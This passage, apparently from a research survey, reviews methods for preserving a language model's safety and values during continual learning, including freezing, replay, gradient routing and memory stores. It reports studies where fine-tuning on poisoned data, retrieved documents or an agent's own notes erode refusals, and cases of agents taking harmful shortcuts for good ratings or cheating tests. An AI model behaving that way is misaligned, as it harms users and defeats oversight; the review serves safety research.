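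This objection applies to some methods more than others. Safe LoRA calculates its subspace once, from the released model and its base version, and uses it however long the later training lasts. Sun and colleagues recalculate theirs at regular intervals and describe their guarantee as first-order, meaning that it holds only for small steps. An exact null-space constraint avoids the problem on the recorded text because its guarantee holds for steps of any size. Freezing does not rely on chosen directions, but it has a similar problem, because the damage moved to later layers.

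Lee and colleagues' successes with freezing and projection don't refute the objection, because they came from short training on at most 100 examples. In one series on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the two largest directions brought refusals back to 85% after one pass through the data, 71% after three and 34% after eight. This decline fits the objection, but it also fits the simpler explanation that more training on harmful answers does more damage. Telling the two apart would require training for a long time on harmless data with a projection in place and measuring refusals often.

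### What would count as success

So far, these methods have been tested mainly on refusals and harmful answers. Sun and colleagues test more widely, including for stereotypes and honesty, but their method protects a model's abilities while its safety behavior changes. There is no reason to expect a constraint built from refusals to protect a model's opinions or its acceptance of oversight, and a model's beliefs about itself can change while it still refuses almost every harmful request.

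In a convincing test, researchers would teach an aligned model true facts from after its training cutoff, then measure whether it could recall the facts and reason with them, and whether its values had changed. The tests of values would need to cover honesty and acceptance of oversight as well as refusal. They would also need to include choices where the odds are stated and the model accepts them, so that better information alone could not explain a different answer. Freezing layers or confining updates would succeed if the model's values changed less than those of an unrestricted model that had learned the same amount.

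Models need to be compared at equal knowledge because a restriction that slows all learning will also slow changes in values. Lee and colleagues' 5% mixture comes close to such a comparison. The frozen model scored about 1.54 on the new task and kept most of its refusals, while the unrestricted model scored about 1.49 and lost nearly all of them. But the unrestricted model must have passed 1.54 on the way to 1.49, and it may still have been refusing at that point. Stopping its training there would show whether freezing preserves more refusals than a shorter run does.

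The result would also have to hold when researchers use different data to choose the protected region. Li, Su and colleagues checked this for a method that identifies the safety-critical entries of a LoRA adapter. The regions it found using ten collections of examples shared 39% of their combined entries in Llama-3-8B, but only 1% in Mistral 7B. If the protected region depends that much on the examples, success with one collection may not extend to requests missing from that collection.

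## Tests of rehearsal, penalties and retraining that hold values in place

Freezing and projection work only if someone finds the right layers or directions. A developer can instead let every weight change, and keep or restore the model's behaviour by penalising change, replaying old examples or retraining the model afterwards. These methods don't require locating safety inside the model, but someone still has to choose which behaviour to preserve.

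### Penalising changes to weights or outputs

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

Here θᵢ,safe is the value of weight i in the safety-trained model. Fᵢ estimates how strongly the model's responses to the old examples depend on that weight. Springer and colleagues' formula for the loss of a skill uses the whole matrix F, but EWC uses only the diagonal, so it penalizes changes to each weight separately.

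EWC can give a harmless change the same penalty as a harmful one. Suppose refusal depends only on the sum of two weights, each with F = 100. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 doesn't affect refusal, while raising both by 0.1 damages it. With λ = 1, the EWC penalty is 1 in both cases.

A developer can also penalise changes in what the model outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the updated model π and the original π₀:

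KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The sum runs over possible responses y to a prompt x. If the only possible responses to a request are to refuse or comply, and the original model refused 99% of the time while the new one refuses 50% of the time, the divergence is about 1.6. But the standard penalty in reinforcement learning covers only prompts from the new training. If those are all maths problems, the model could lose its refusals without being penalised.

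### Replaying old examples

Rehearsal addresses this gap by including harmful requests and refusals in the new training. Dark experience replay (DER) also stores the old model's logits, the raw scores it gave to every possible next token. With z for the stored scores and f(x) for the current ones, it minimises

L = L_new + λ E‖f(x) − z‖²

where E is an average over the stored examples. A written refusal shows only that "I" was the right first word. The scores also record that "Sorry" came a close second and that "Sure" was very unlikely.

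A third method, A-GEM, uses stored examples only to check the direction of each update. If the new gradient would raise the average loss on the safety examples, A-GEM removes the conflicting part. Sun and colleagues did not test the reverse version of their projection, which works the same way except that A-GEM keeps any part of an update that would improve safety.

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, lists storage and privacy among the drawbacks of rehearsal. These drawbacks matter less for safety examples, because a developer needs few of them and usually has them already.

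### A comparison of the methods

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared these methods. They safety-trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sounded similar, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school maths, film-review classification or Python programming. In the "poisoned" runs, a tenth of the new data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows how often harmful test requests succeeded, and the model's scores on its new tasks after harmless training.

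| Method | Maths, harmless data | Code, harmless data | Maths, poisoned data | Code, poisoned data | Maths score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 46.4% | 76.7% | 86.9% | 24.8 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8% | 8.7% | – | – | 23.8 | 8.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 20.4 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 0.4% | 16.6% | 6.8% | 22.6 | 20.7 |
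| DER | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 22.0 | 18.9 |
| SafeInstr (plain rehearsal) | – | – | 5.8% | 7.2% | – | – |

EWC left the maths model unsafe and more than halved the code model's score, as one might expect from a penalty that weights changes wrongly. Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in the last layer's activations on the new data, did much better without storing any safety examples. However, its published attack rates are identical for harmless and poisoned data on all three tasks, which may be a copying error. When harmful examples made up a fifth of the maths data, its attack rate was 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER.

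On harmless data, A-GEM was about as safe as DER and learned the new tasks slightly better. DER was safer when the data was poisoned, which Alssum and colleagues credit to its combination of replay and stored scores. The comparison with SafeInstr suggests that replay provided most of the protection, since replay alone cut successful attacks on the maths model from 76.7% to 5.8%, and DER lowered the rate only a few points further. Lisa, an existing defence, was slightly safer than DER on the poisoned maths and code data, but the model learned less code.

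The results extend to two other model families, though only for maths. With DER, attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time on Mistral 7B and 4.0% on Gemma 2B, compared with 83.7% and 78.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. All of these models learned skills, so the comparison does not show how well the methods would work with new facts.

### What the stored examples cover

Rehearsal can preserve more than the stored examples cover, at least for refusals. Alssum and colleagues took their stored examples from one collection and tested the models on three others. Even with 50 stored examples, DER kept the attack rate on poisoned maths data at 3.5%, so the model evidently generalised from a few refusals to many other harmful requests.

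Refusal also generalised to harmless requests. After poisoned training, the DER models refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while ordinary fine-tuning left the rate at about 1%. DER's buffer contained harmful requests paired with refusals, but none of the harmless look-alikes from the original safety training. Including some of those might have taught the models which requests not to refuse.

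The experiments tested only harmful requests and refusals, so they provide less evidence about other values. To protect honesty or acceptance of oversight, a developer would probably need to store examples of those too.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, rehearse a wider range of preferences, which a model learns one after another. Their loss for each pair of good and bad responses is

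L = −(1 − σ(r))² log σ(r)

where σ(r) is the model's confidence in the good response. At 90% confidence, the squared factor is 0.01, so training almost ignores the pair until the model starts to forget it. They report better retention than existing methods. But their buffer takes in a fifth of each new task's data and discards the oldest examples when it is full. Over a long deployment, the values taught first would be the first to leave, unless the developer exempted them.

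Rehearsal can also preserve decisions that should change. If new facts made a stored refusal out of date, DER would still pull the model back towards it. Developers could avoid some of these conflicts by storing decisions that state the relevant risks, since new information about the world would not change the right answer in those cases.

### Learning from a model's own outputs

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to copy answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's old abilities.

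Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A simple curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image network. The image network was shown a digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so many sets of answers were equally correct. When the researchers trained it on the correct answers closest to its existing outputs, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The reduced forgetting therefore seems to come from choosing a solution near the model's current behaviour. Reinforcement learning tends to do this because it can reward only answers the model already gives.

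In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) confirmed reinforcement learning's advantage but disputed part of the explanation. When Llama-3.1-8B learned from general-knowledge questions, copying a larger model's answers raised its score on those questions by 11 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 15 points with no loss on other tasks. Removing the explicit KL penalty usually made little difference, and divergence from the original model did not always predict forgetting. Forgetting depended more on whether the data was fresh. Copying answers that the original model had written in a single batch still caused severe forgetting, but writing a new batch before each pass through the data prevented most of it. Jackson and colleagues similarly retrain Cursor's Composer every few hours, partly so that the feedback is about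 nearly the same model they are training.

These studies mostly measured skills. Chen, Razin and colleagues included two safety datasets, but averaged the scores with those for maths and other abilities. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested safety directly in Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning on maths or code tasks with checkable answers. The share of harmful responses fell by 3 percentage points on average, but rose by 25 points in two models that had learned by copying worked solutions.

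The comparison is imperfect because other laboratories made the two copying models, with different data. The average for reinforcement learning also includes models without safety training, which had little safety to lose and whose improvement lowered the average. In the 32-billion-parameter model that had been aligned beforehand, harmful responses on the largest test set rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. That is still far below the 27.5% and 50.3% of the copying models, which started from the same version of Qwen.

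Cho and colleagues also prove that safety stays constant if success and safety are independent across the model's possible responses to a prompt. That condition is plausible for arithmetic, but it would fail for a coding assistant that could pass its tests by cheating, because reinforcement learning would reward the cheating.

New facts raise a different problem because a model can't be rewarded for an answer it never gives. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher's input includes a worked example. The student writes an answer, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. In a tool-use test, adding the example raised the model's success rate from 42% to 100%, yet the teacher stayed closer to the original model than a conventionally fine-tuned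 model did (a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26).

They also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its training cutoff, and report that it learned more and forgot less than with ordinary fine-tuning, but they were trying to prevent the loss of abilities rather than values. Graham and colleagues give some reason to think the method might preserve values better too, because slanted economics examples had little effect on a model's other opinions when placed in its input, but a large effect when used for training. Nobody appears to have tested whether the effect stays small when a student model learns from a teacher that has such examples in its input.

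### Adding a trait during training to keep it out of the weights

Preventative steering uses persona vectors, the directions in a model's activations that track character traits. If training data would make a model more sycophantic, the developer adds the sycophancy vector to its activations during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose fitting the data requires a shift of 2 along that direction. If the vector supplies the full 2, training doesn't push the weights to produce the shift, but if it supplies only 1, training still pushes them to produce the remaining 1.

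Earlier work recommended preventative persona steering because it preserved general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested how it affected refusals. They trained three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. The models' refusals changed, even though their general knowledge scores stayed nearly the same.

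With hallucination data, full steering cut the success rate of harmful requests from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Hallucination fell much less and remained at 70% or more in every model. With sycophancy data, the changes were smaller and differed across safety tests. Qwen2.5-14B did not change on one test and improved slightly on another, but on a third its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%.

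The large improvements may mostly be reductions in damage that the training itself caused. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of harmful requests after training on hallucination data, compared with 8% after training on sycophancy data. Steering may have prevented some of that damage by making the model learn less from the data. A control with a random vector of the same size would help to show whether the steering vector's direction mattered. Tang and colleagues also ran each setting only once, but their results are enough to show that suppressing one trait can change another. The method can only target traits the developer expects the data to teach.

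### Repeating character training

Safety training currently has the advantage of coming near the end of a model's development. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues point out that learning after release removes this advantage. They suggest restoring it with a small amount of character training before each daily redeployment, in a protocol like the one Jackson and colleagues describe. Only the daily schedule comes from Cursor's published procedure, which does not mention character training.

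Retraining can work quickly, at least for refusals, which Guo and colleagues restored with ten examples. Daily retraining could weaken other abilities. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) reduce this loss by training a model to learn from a frozen copy of itself that has safety guidance in its input. The combined score for safety and reasoning was up to 8.85 points higher than with other forms of distillation. The changes were concentrated near the first words of a response, which determine whether the model complies, so the method may do less for values that show up later.

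How often a developer would have to retrain a model depends on how long its values last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B compassion for animals, a value that ordinary safety training largely neglects. They trained one version on about 2,500 synthetic documents linking AI assistants with concern for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both versions then received ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. An AI judge scored their reasoning on 26 questions about animal welfare.

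| Unrelated examples since | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage was almost gone after 5,000 examples. Both scores rose between the last two tests, although none of the training was about animals, so the scores must partly depend on the style of the answers. The original comparison also favoured the documents, which contained about 27 times as much relevant text. Neither problem easily explains the early fall of 29 points.

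An earlier study by Tice and colleagues found that values from such documents persisted through later fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest the order of training explains the difference, because Tice and colleagues started from base models. But one of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's own experiments also started from a base model, and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced the model's compassion scores.

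In the same experiment, reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs did not reduce compassion. This is a rare test of the method on a value other than refusal, though reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning may have changed the model by different amounts. If ordinary fine-tuning can erase most of a newly taught value within 2,500 examples, a developer should schedule character training by how many examples the model has learned from, since a busy system could process 2,500 in minutes.

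## Tests of storing new knowledge outside the main weights

Rehearsal and repeated character training are meant to preserve a model's values while its weights change. A developer can instead leave the tested weights unchanged and store new knowledge elsewhere, such as in a text file, a removable set of extra weights or a memory inside the network. This can make the knowledge easier to remove, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep behaving as it did in testing.

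### Notes, adapters and side memories

Saved notes and retrieved documents store new knowledge as text, the option furthest from the core model. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) explains that most deployed agents use stores like this because people can inspect them, whereas a user's birthday, for example, is hard to find in a model's weights.

A LoRA adapter is more closely tied to the main weights. A developer who keeps it separate can remove it later, but Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* that it affects every input until then, so an adapter trained on tax law is also active when someone asks for malware. LoRA training on ordinary examples alone made Guo and colleagues' Llama model less safe.

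Some knowledge editors therefore use a side memory that switches on only for relevant inputs. GRACE, from 2023, stores the activations that a question produces at one layer, along with a replacement output that leads to the new answer. If a later input produces activations within a set distance of the stored ones, GRACE uses the replacement. Otherwise the model runs as before. If the limit is 1, a rephrased question at distance 0.8 gets the new answer, but one at 1.3 gets the old answer. Raising the limit to 1.5 would fix the second question, but it would also trigger the replacement for an unrelated question at 1.4.

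WISE, from 2024, copies a weight matrix W from one layer and trains only the copy, W′. For an input with activations a, it calculates

‖a(W′ − W)‖

and uses the copy if the result is above a threshold. Training pushes this number up for edited facts and down for unrelated text.

Any input that doesn't trigger the side memory gets exactly the response it would have got before, which is a stronger guarantee than AlphaEdit offers. But a harmful question about an edited subject could trigger the memory, and the guarantee wouldn't cover it. The memory may also fail to trigger when a question depends on the new fact without mentioning it, and the model would then reason from the old fact.

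### Changing a few slots per fact

Sparse memory layers are even closer to the core, because the model reads from them on every input. A memory layer is a large table of slots, each with a learned key and value. For each token, the layer finds the slots whose keys best match the current activations and combines their values. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) put a table of a million slots into one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The layer read 32 slots in each of four lookups per token, so most of the table had no effect on any given token.

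Training every slot that a new text reads still caused catastrophic forgetting, probably because some of those slots also serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score(i) = r(i) × log[(B + 1) / (b(i) + 1)]

Here r(i) is the share of the current batch's reads that go to slot i, B is the number of background batches of ordinary text, and b(i) is the number of those that read the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that gets 1% of the current batch's reads and is read in nine background batches scores 0.01 × log(1001/10), or about 0.046. A slot that every background batch reads scores 0, however heavily the new text uses it. In the main experiment, each step trained only the 500 highest-scoring slots and froze everything else.

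Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, each in several paraphrases, then measured how far its score dropped on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Gupta, Shah and colleagues later tried the method on a smaller chat model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They added memory to three layers, trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions, and tested its general knowledge with TriviaQA.

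| Training method | Lin: drop on NaturalQuestions | Gupta: gain on medical exam | Gupta: loss on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% | 5.4 points | 9.3 points |
| LoRA | 71% | 4.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Sparse memory | 11% | 2.5 points | 0.4 points |

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the others did. Part of its advantage came from a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), but they report that it still forgot less when all three methods used the same one. In the second study it learned only about half as much. It still lost far less per point gained than LoRA did, although stopping LoRA at 2.5 points would make the comparison fairer. The memory layers also had to be added alongside the model's original feed-forward parts. When Gupta and colleagues replaced those parts with memory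 layers, the model lost 5 to 8 points on TriviaQA and learned little. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports minimal forgetting with memory layers added to pre-trained models, while full fine-tuning badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

These studies measured knowledge and skills. Lin and colleagues used a base model, which hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether their chat model still refused them. Nobody appears to have published such a test for sparse memory.

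A developer might be able to protect refusals by including harmful requests and refusals in the background text, which would lower the ranking of the slots they use. Training changes only the values in the chosen slots, so the model responds exactly as before to any input that uses none of them. Lin and colleagues saw much more forgetting when they used the new trivia questions themselves as the background, so the choice of background matters. But they also found that a typical fact is spread over 100 to 500 slots, and a new harmful request on the same subject might well use some of them.

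Memory slots are also much harder to inspect than notes. A developer could save the old contents of the changed slots and restore them later, provided the model had not stored another fact in the same slots since, but could not easily read the slots to find out what the model had learned. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, describes learned memory modules as difficult to audit and delete, and recommends keeping edit logs and testing whether each update has spread to unrelated contexts.

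### Training knowledge into a chosen place

Notes, adapters and side memories add a compartment to a finished model. Gradient routing builds compartments during the original training and controls what each one learns. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the training data determine which weights each example may change. For an example z, the update to region r of the network is

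θ_r,new = θ_r − η m_r(z) ∇_r L(z)

In the simplest case, m_r(z) is 1 if example z may change region r and 0 if it may not. Layer freezing uses the same mask for every example, but here a page about viruses can have a different mask from a page about football. The whole network still produces the output.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved some of its weights for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the program set the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Unlabelled articles could change all the weights. At the same level of general knowledge, deleting the reserved weights after training removed more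 biology knowledge than leaving biology articles out of the training data. The method needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

Masking can do better than filtering because labels are never complete. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it as usual. Shilov and colleagues found that with masking, missed examples still mostly changed the reserved weights, presumably because those weights already held the relevant concepts. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Less of the missed material leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest is tiny by current standards.

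The compartments do not always separate knowledge cleanly. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology into a chosen region and then deleted that region. The model's loss rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The intended difference appeared only after brief retraining, when loss was 0.18 higher than at the start on virology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

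Cloud and colleagues also came close to confining a value to one module. They trained a small agent to walk to two kinds of square on a grid, diamonds and ghosts, although they wanted it to seek only diamonds. When the training program could check which kind the agent had reached, it updated only the module for that kind. After they switched off the ghost module, the agent headed for diamonds, even where the program could not have checked. With 5% of squares checkable, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many checkable squares. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same idea to unwanted behaviour that arises in reinforcement learning.

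A developer could use routing to send everything a model learns after release into one region of its weights, and delete the region if something went wrong. Until it was deleted, the region would contribute to every response, as an adapter does, so it could still weaken refusals. Shilov and colleagues trained the rest of their network to work without the reserved weights, which makes deletion safe but doesn't limit what those weights do before they are deleted.

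Routing values into a separate region looks harder. Someone would have to label the examples that teach values, and a grid with two goals gives little idea of how to label examples for honesty. Freezing the region later would not stop other weights from overriding it. *Safin-1* (2026) tries a related arrangement, in which the language model stays frozen and safety training changes only a separate persistent state. This could help a developer update safety behaviour without disturbing knowledge, but updating knowledge without disturbing safety is the harder task here.

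### The case for keeping memory in text

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favours storing most of what a model learns after release as text rather than changing its weights. A second model could monitor an agent's notes for signs of a changed goal, and would see everything the agent had retained as well as its current task. A filter could check what the agent had decided to keep, which may reveal more than the raw material. People could then correct or delete bad notes.

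Subramani and colleagues also describe how text can be more dangerous. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, someone (or the agent itself) can copy them and start another agent with the same character, without stealing any weights. Agents that share a notes file can also pick up bad habits from each other.

The other objection is that text may not be enough. Lin and colleagues accept that retrieval is the natural way to supply facts today, but doubt that it suits skills such as coding, where it is hard to know which past experience to look up. Steven Byrnes goes further and argues that language models can't invent one new field after another at all. He offers his argument about weight changes only in case he is wrong about that. Subramani and colleagues think text may be enough for most ordinary jobs. This is compatible with Byrnes's view, because ordinary tasks, such as remembering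 that a function was renamed, don't require inventing new fields.

### Fixed weights and changed behaviour

A model that learns only through text does not automatically keep its values, even though its weights stay the same. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested a similar case in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* by putting 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the paragraphs and 9.2% with them. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed.

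The paragraphs seldom contained the harmful answer. Even when they were all safe, Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers was 7.9%. Sometimes a model repurposed harmless information, such as turning a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from its own knowledge, despite being told to use only the documents. That instruction may have contributed to the harmful answers, because the models were given a different one when they answered without documents. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources differs from the requests in safety training.

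A later study, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), found a less general problem. It gave five small open models harmful questions whose answers appear on Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6% correctly without documents, 41% when one of the documents contained the answer, and 4% when the documents covered the same topic but lacked the answer. With documents that lacked the answer, the rate of harmful responses from three of the five models returned to about its no-document level or below. Qwen-2.5-7B was the clear exception. It refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when given related ones, it noted that they lacked the answer and then supplied a method anyway.

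Every model gave its safest answers when given random documents, so a long input alone doesn't explain the harm. But models often declined because the documents didn't help, not because the request was harmful, so some of that safety was accidental. The two studies used different questions, judges and versions of Llama, any of which could explain why harmless documents did more damage in the first study.

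A model's opinions can also change as its context grows. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after various activities. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. When the models were asked to act instead, for example by choosing a tool, both changed their behavior about 40% of the time.

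Debate is meant to change minds, so tests of reading are a better guide to ordinary use. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions, and GPT-5 on 13.5%. GPT-5 changed its stated positions only 1.7% of the time after web research, which left mostly short excerpts in the input, so random variation probably explains little of its larger shifts.

When Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, the shifts in opinion did not consistently shrink. The text's general outlook seems to have mattered more than its arguments on the question, which might have justified a change of opinion. Models infer a speaker from their training data in a similar way, but here the effect needed no training.

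An agent's own notes can have a larger effect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a standard set of software problems three times and write down the strategies it had learned. With these strategies in its input, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A control with the same amount of unrelated text would help show how much of this change came from the strategies themselves.

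They also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory linked a shortcut to good ratings. In the next case, the shortcut harmed the user or the business, yet the models took it 71.8% of the time on average. They never took it without the memory. In a longer simulation, a customer service agent behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Its behaviour had suddenly collapsed by round 60.

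The refund agent's values may not have changed. If it already wanted good ratings, it only learned a fact about how to get them. That explanation works less well for a medical agent in another case, which told a patient with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing because reassurance had earned good ratings before. Either way, the developer has an agent that behaves badly even though nobody has changed its weights.

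Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusals rose to 66.9%, and the models took the harmful shortcuts 51.4% of the time.

### What deletion can undo

A developer can test whether a stored memory caused a bad response by running the same request with and without that memory, as Shao and colleagues did. Removing notes one at a time might then identify the refund that led to the response. Restoring an earlier copy of the weights would also undo a harmful update, but it would discard everything the model had learned since, whereas deleting a note leaves the others in place.

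Inspection is less dependable than deletion. In An and colleagues' study, 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed documents that the judges had classified as safe, so someone who approved each document separately would have missed most of the danger. But deletion can't recover a refund that the agent has already paid, and it may leave behind later notes that the deleted one influenced.

A developer who stores new knowledge as text therefore still has to repeat the safety tests with the memory loaded. Subramani and colleagues expect this to be difficult before release, because evaluators can't easily construct the connected experiences that an agent will build up over months of work.

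## Sorting training data into factual and value-laden

A developer could sort the data before training, keeping what teaches facts and skills and dropping what is value-laden. Freezing, rehearsal and side memories don't include this step. Value-laden data is anything that expresses or rewards a judgment of what is good, permitted or preferable, such as an essay that excuses fraud or a user's thumbs-up for a coding assistant that wrote malware after first refusing.

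### Labelling text by its meaning

News researchers have long trained classifiers to separate fact from opinion. For *A Corpus for Sentence-level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (2023), pairs of annotators labelled 1,049 sentences as objective or subjective. Their agreement was 0.51 at first, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.83 after they discussed the ambiguous sentences, and a third person settled the last 89. A classifier in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) has F1 scores of 0.78 on English sentences, 0.87 on Turkish and 0.74 on German. F1 combines the share of subjective sentences a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

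Such classifiers follow rules written for a different purpose. The instructions in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), an entry in a subjectivity-detection contest, count a sentence as objective if it contains a direct quote, because the task concerns only the journalist's own opinions. A sentence quoting a politician's claim that tax evasion is a duty would therefore count as objective. A guess that the drought will last until spring would count as subjective, although it expresses no value.

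Value detectors come closer to what a developer needs. Many use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people independently chose the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts from a list of ten, and made the same choice 62.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for chance:

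κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With ten values, chance agreement is about 10%, so κ = (0.624 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.58. People agree better when they only have to say whether a value is present. Two annotators reached a κ of 0.81 on that question in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), though all 240 texts came from a language model, which may write more plainly than people do. In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), annotators reading Dutch residents' comments on energy policy agreed well about the topic but relatively poorly about the values.

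A detector also reflects the views of the people who labelled its training data. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), people from Western backgrounds did all the labelling for one widely available training set, which has 5,270 arguments labelled with 54 values. Some values are also much harder to detect than others. In *Whose Values?* (2025), posts that a classifier had flagged for hedonism got an average human rating of 2.46 for that value, compared with 0.96 for other posts. For dominance, the averages were 0.47 and 0.37.

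Language models can do the labelling too. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) had a Claude model rate 700,000 of Anthropic's user conversations on a four-level scale from purely objective to purely subjective. It put 44% on the subjective half of the scale. A second model then listed the values Claude had shown in those conversations, 3,307 in all. People checked 90 of the ratings and found 97.8% on the correct half of the scale. In another 80 conversations, the listed values matched human judgment 98.8% of the time.

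The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because reviewers saw the model's list and then decided whether it covered the values they would have named. That is much easier than producing the same list independently. Huang and colleagues also did not measure how often the reviewers agreed with each other. And their scale suits a study of conversations better than a filter for training data. "How should we structure our microservices?" counts as mostly subjective, but a coding assistant needs to learn how to answer questions like that.

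Some texts would be hard to sort however good the labeller was:

- **Selected facts.** A leaflet that lists only a drug's benefits can be true in every sentence and still mislead. The slanted economics answers that changed GPT-4.1's politics contained nothing false either.
- **Guidelines and loaded words.** The new blood-pressure guideline and the sentence "the emperor was cruel" each state a fact and make a judgment.
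- **Writing on request.** Huang and colleagues were unsure whether a prayer that Claude had written for a user showed that Claude valued religious devotion.
- **Estimates.** *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the company was OpenAI. Either answer alone looks like an ordinary forecast.

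### What a 5% error rate does to a large dataset

Suppose a developer has a million training items, 1% of them value-laden and the rest factual, and a classifier that labels 95% of each kind correctly.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Factual | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged items (16%) are value-laden, because such items are rare in the data. If they made up 30% of the data, 89% of the items flagged by the same classifier would be value-laden.

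A classifier's false alarms could keep the model from learning whole subjects. Losing 5% of the factual items at random would do little harm, but the classifier will wrongly flag more pages about medicine, law and history than pages about sorting algorithms.

Rechecking the flagged items with a second classifier would help. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would confirm 9,025 of the value-laden items and only 2,475 of the factual ones, so 78% of the remaining flags would be right. But the number of value-laden items missed would rise from 500 to 975. The two classifiers would probably also make mistakes on the same guidelines and loaded words, which would make the second check less useful than this.

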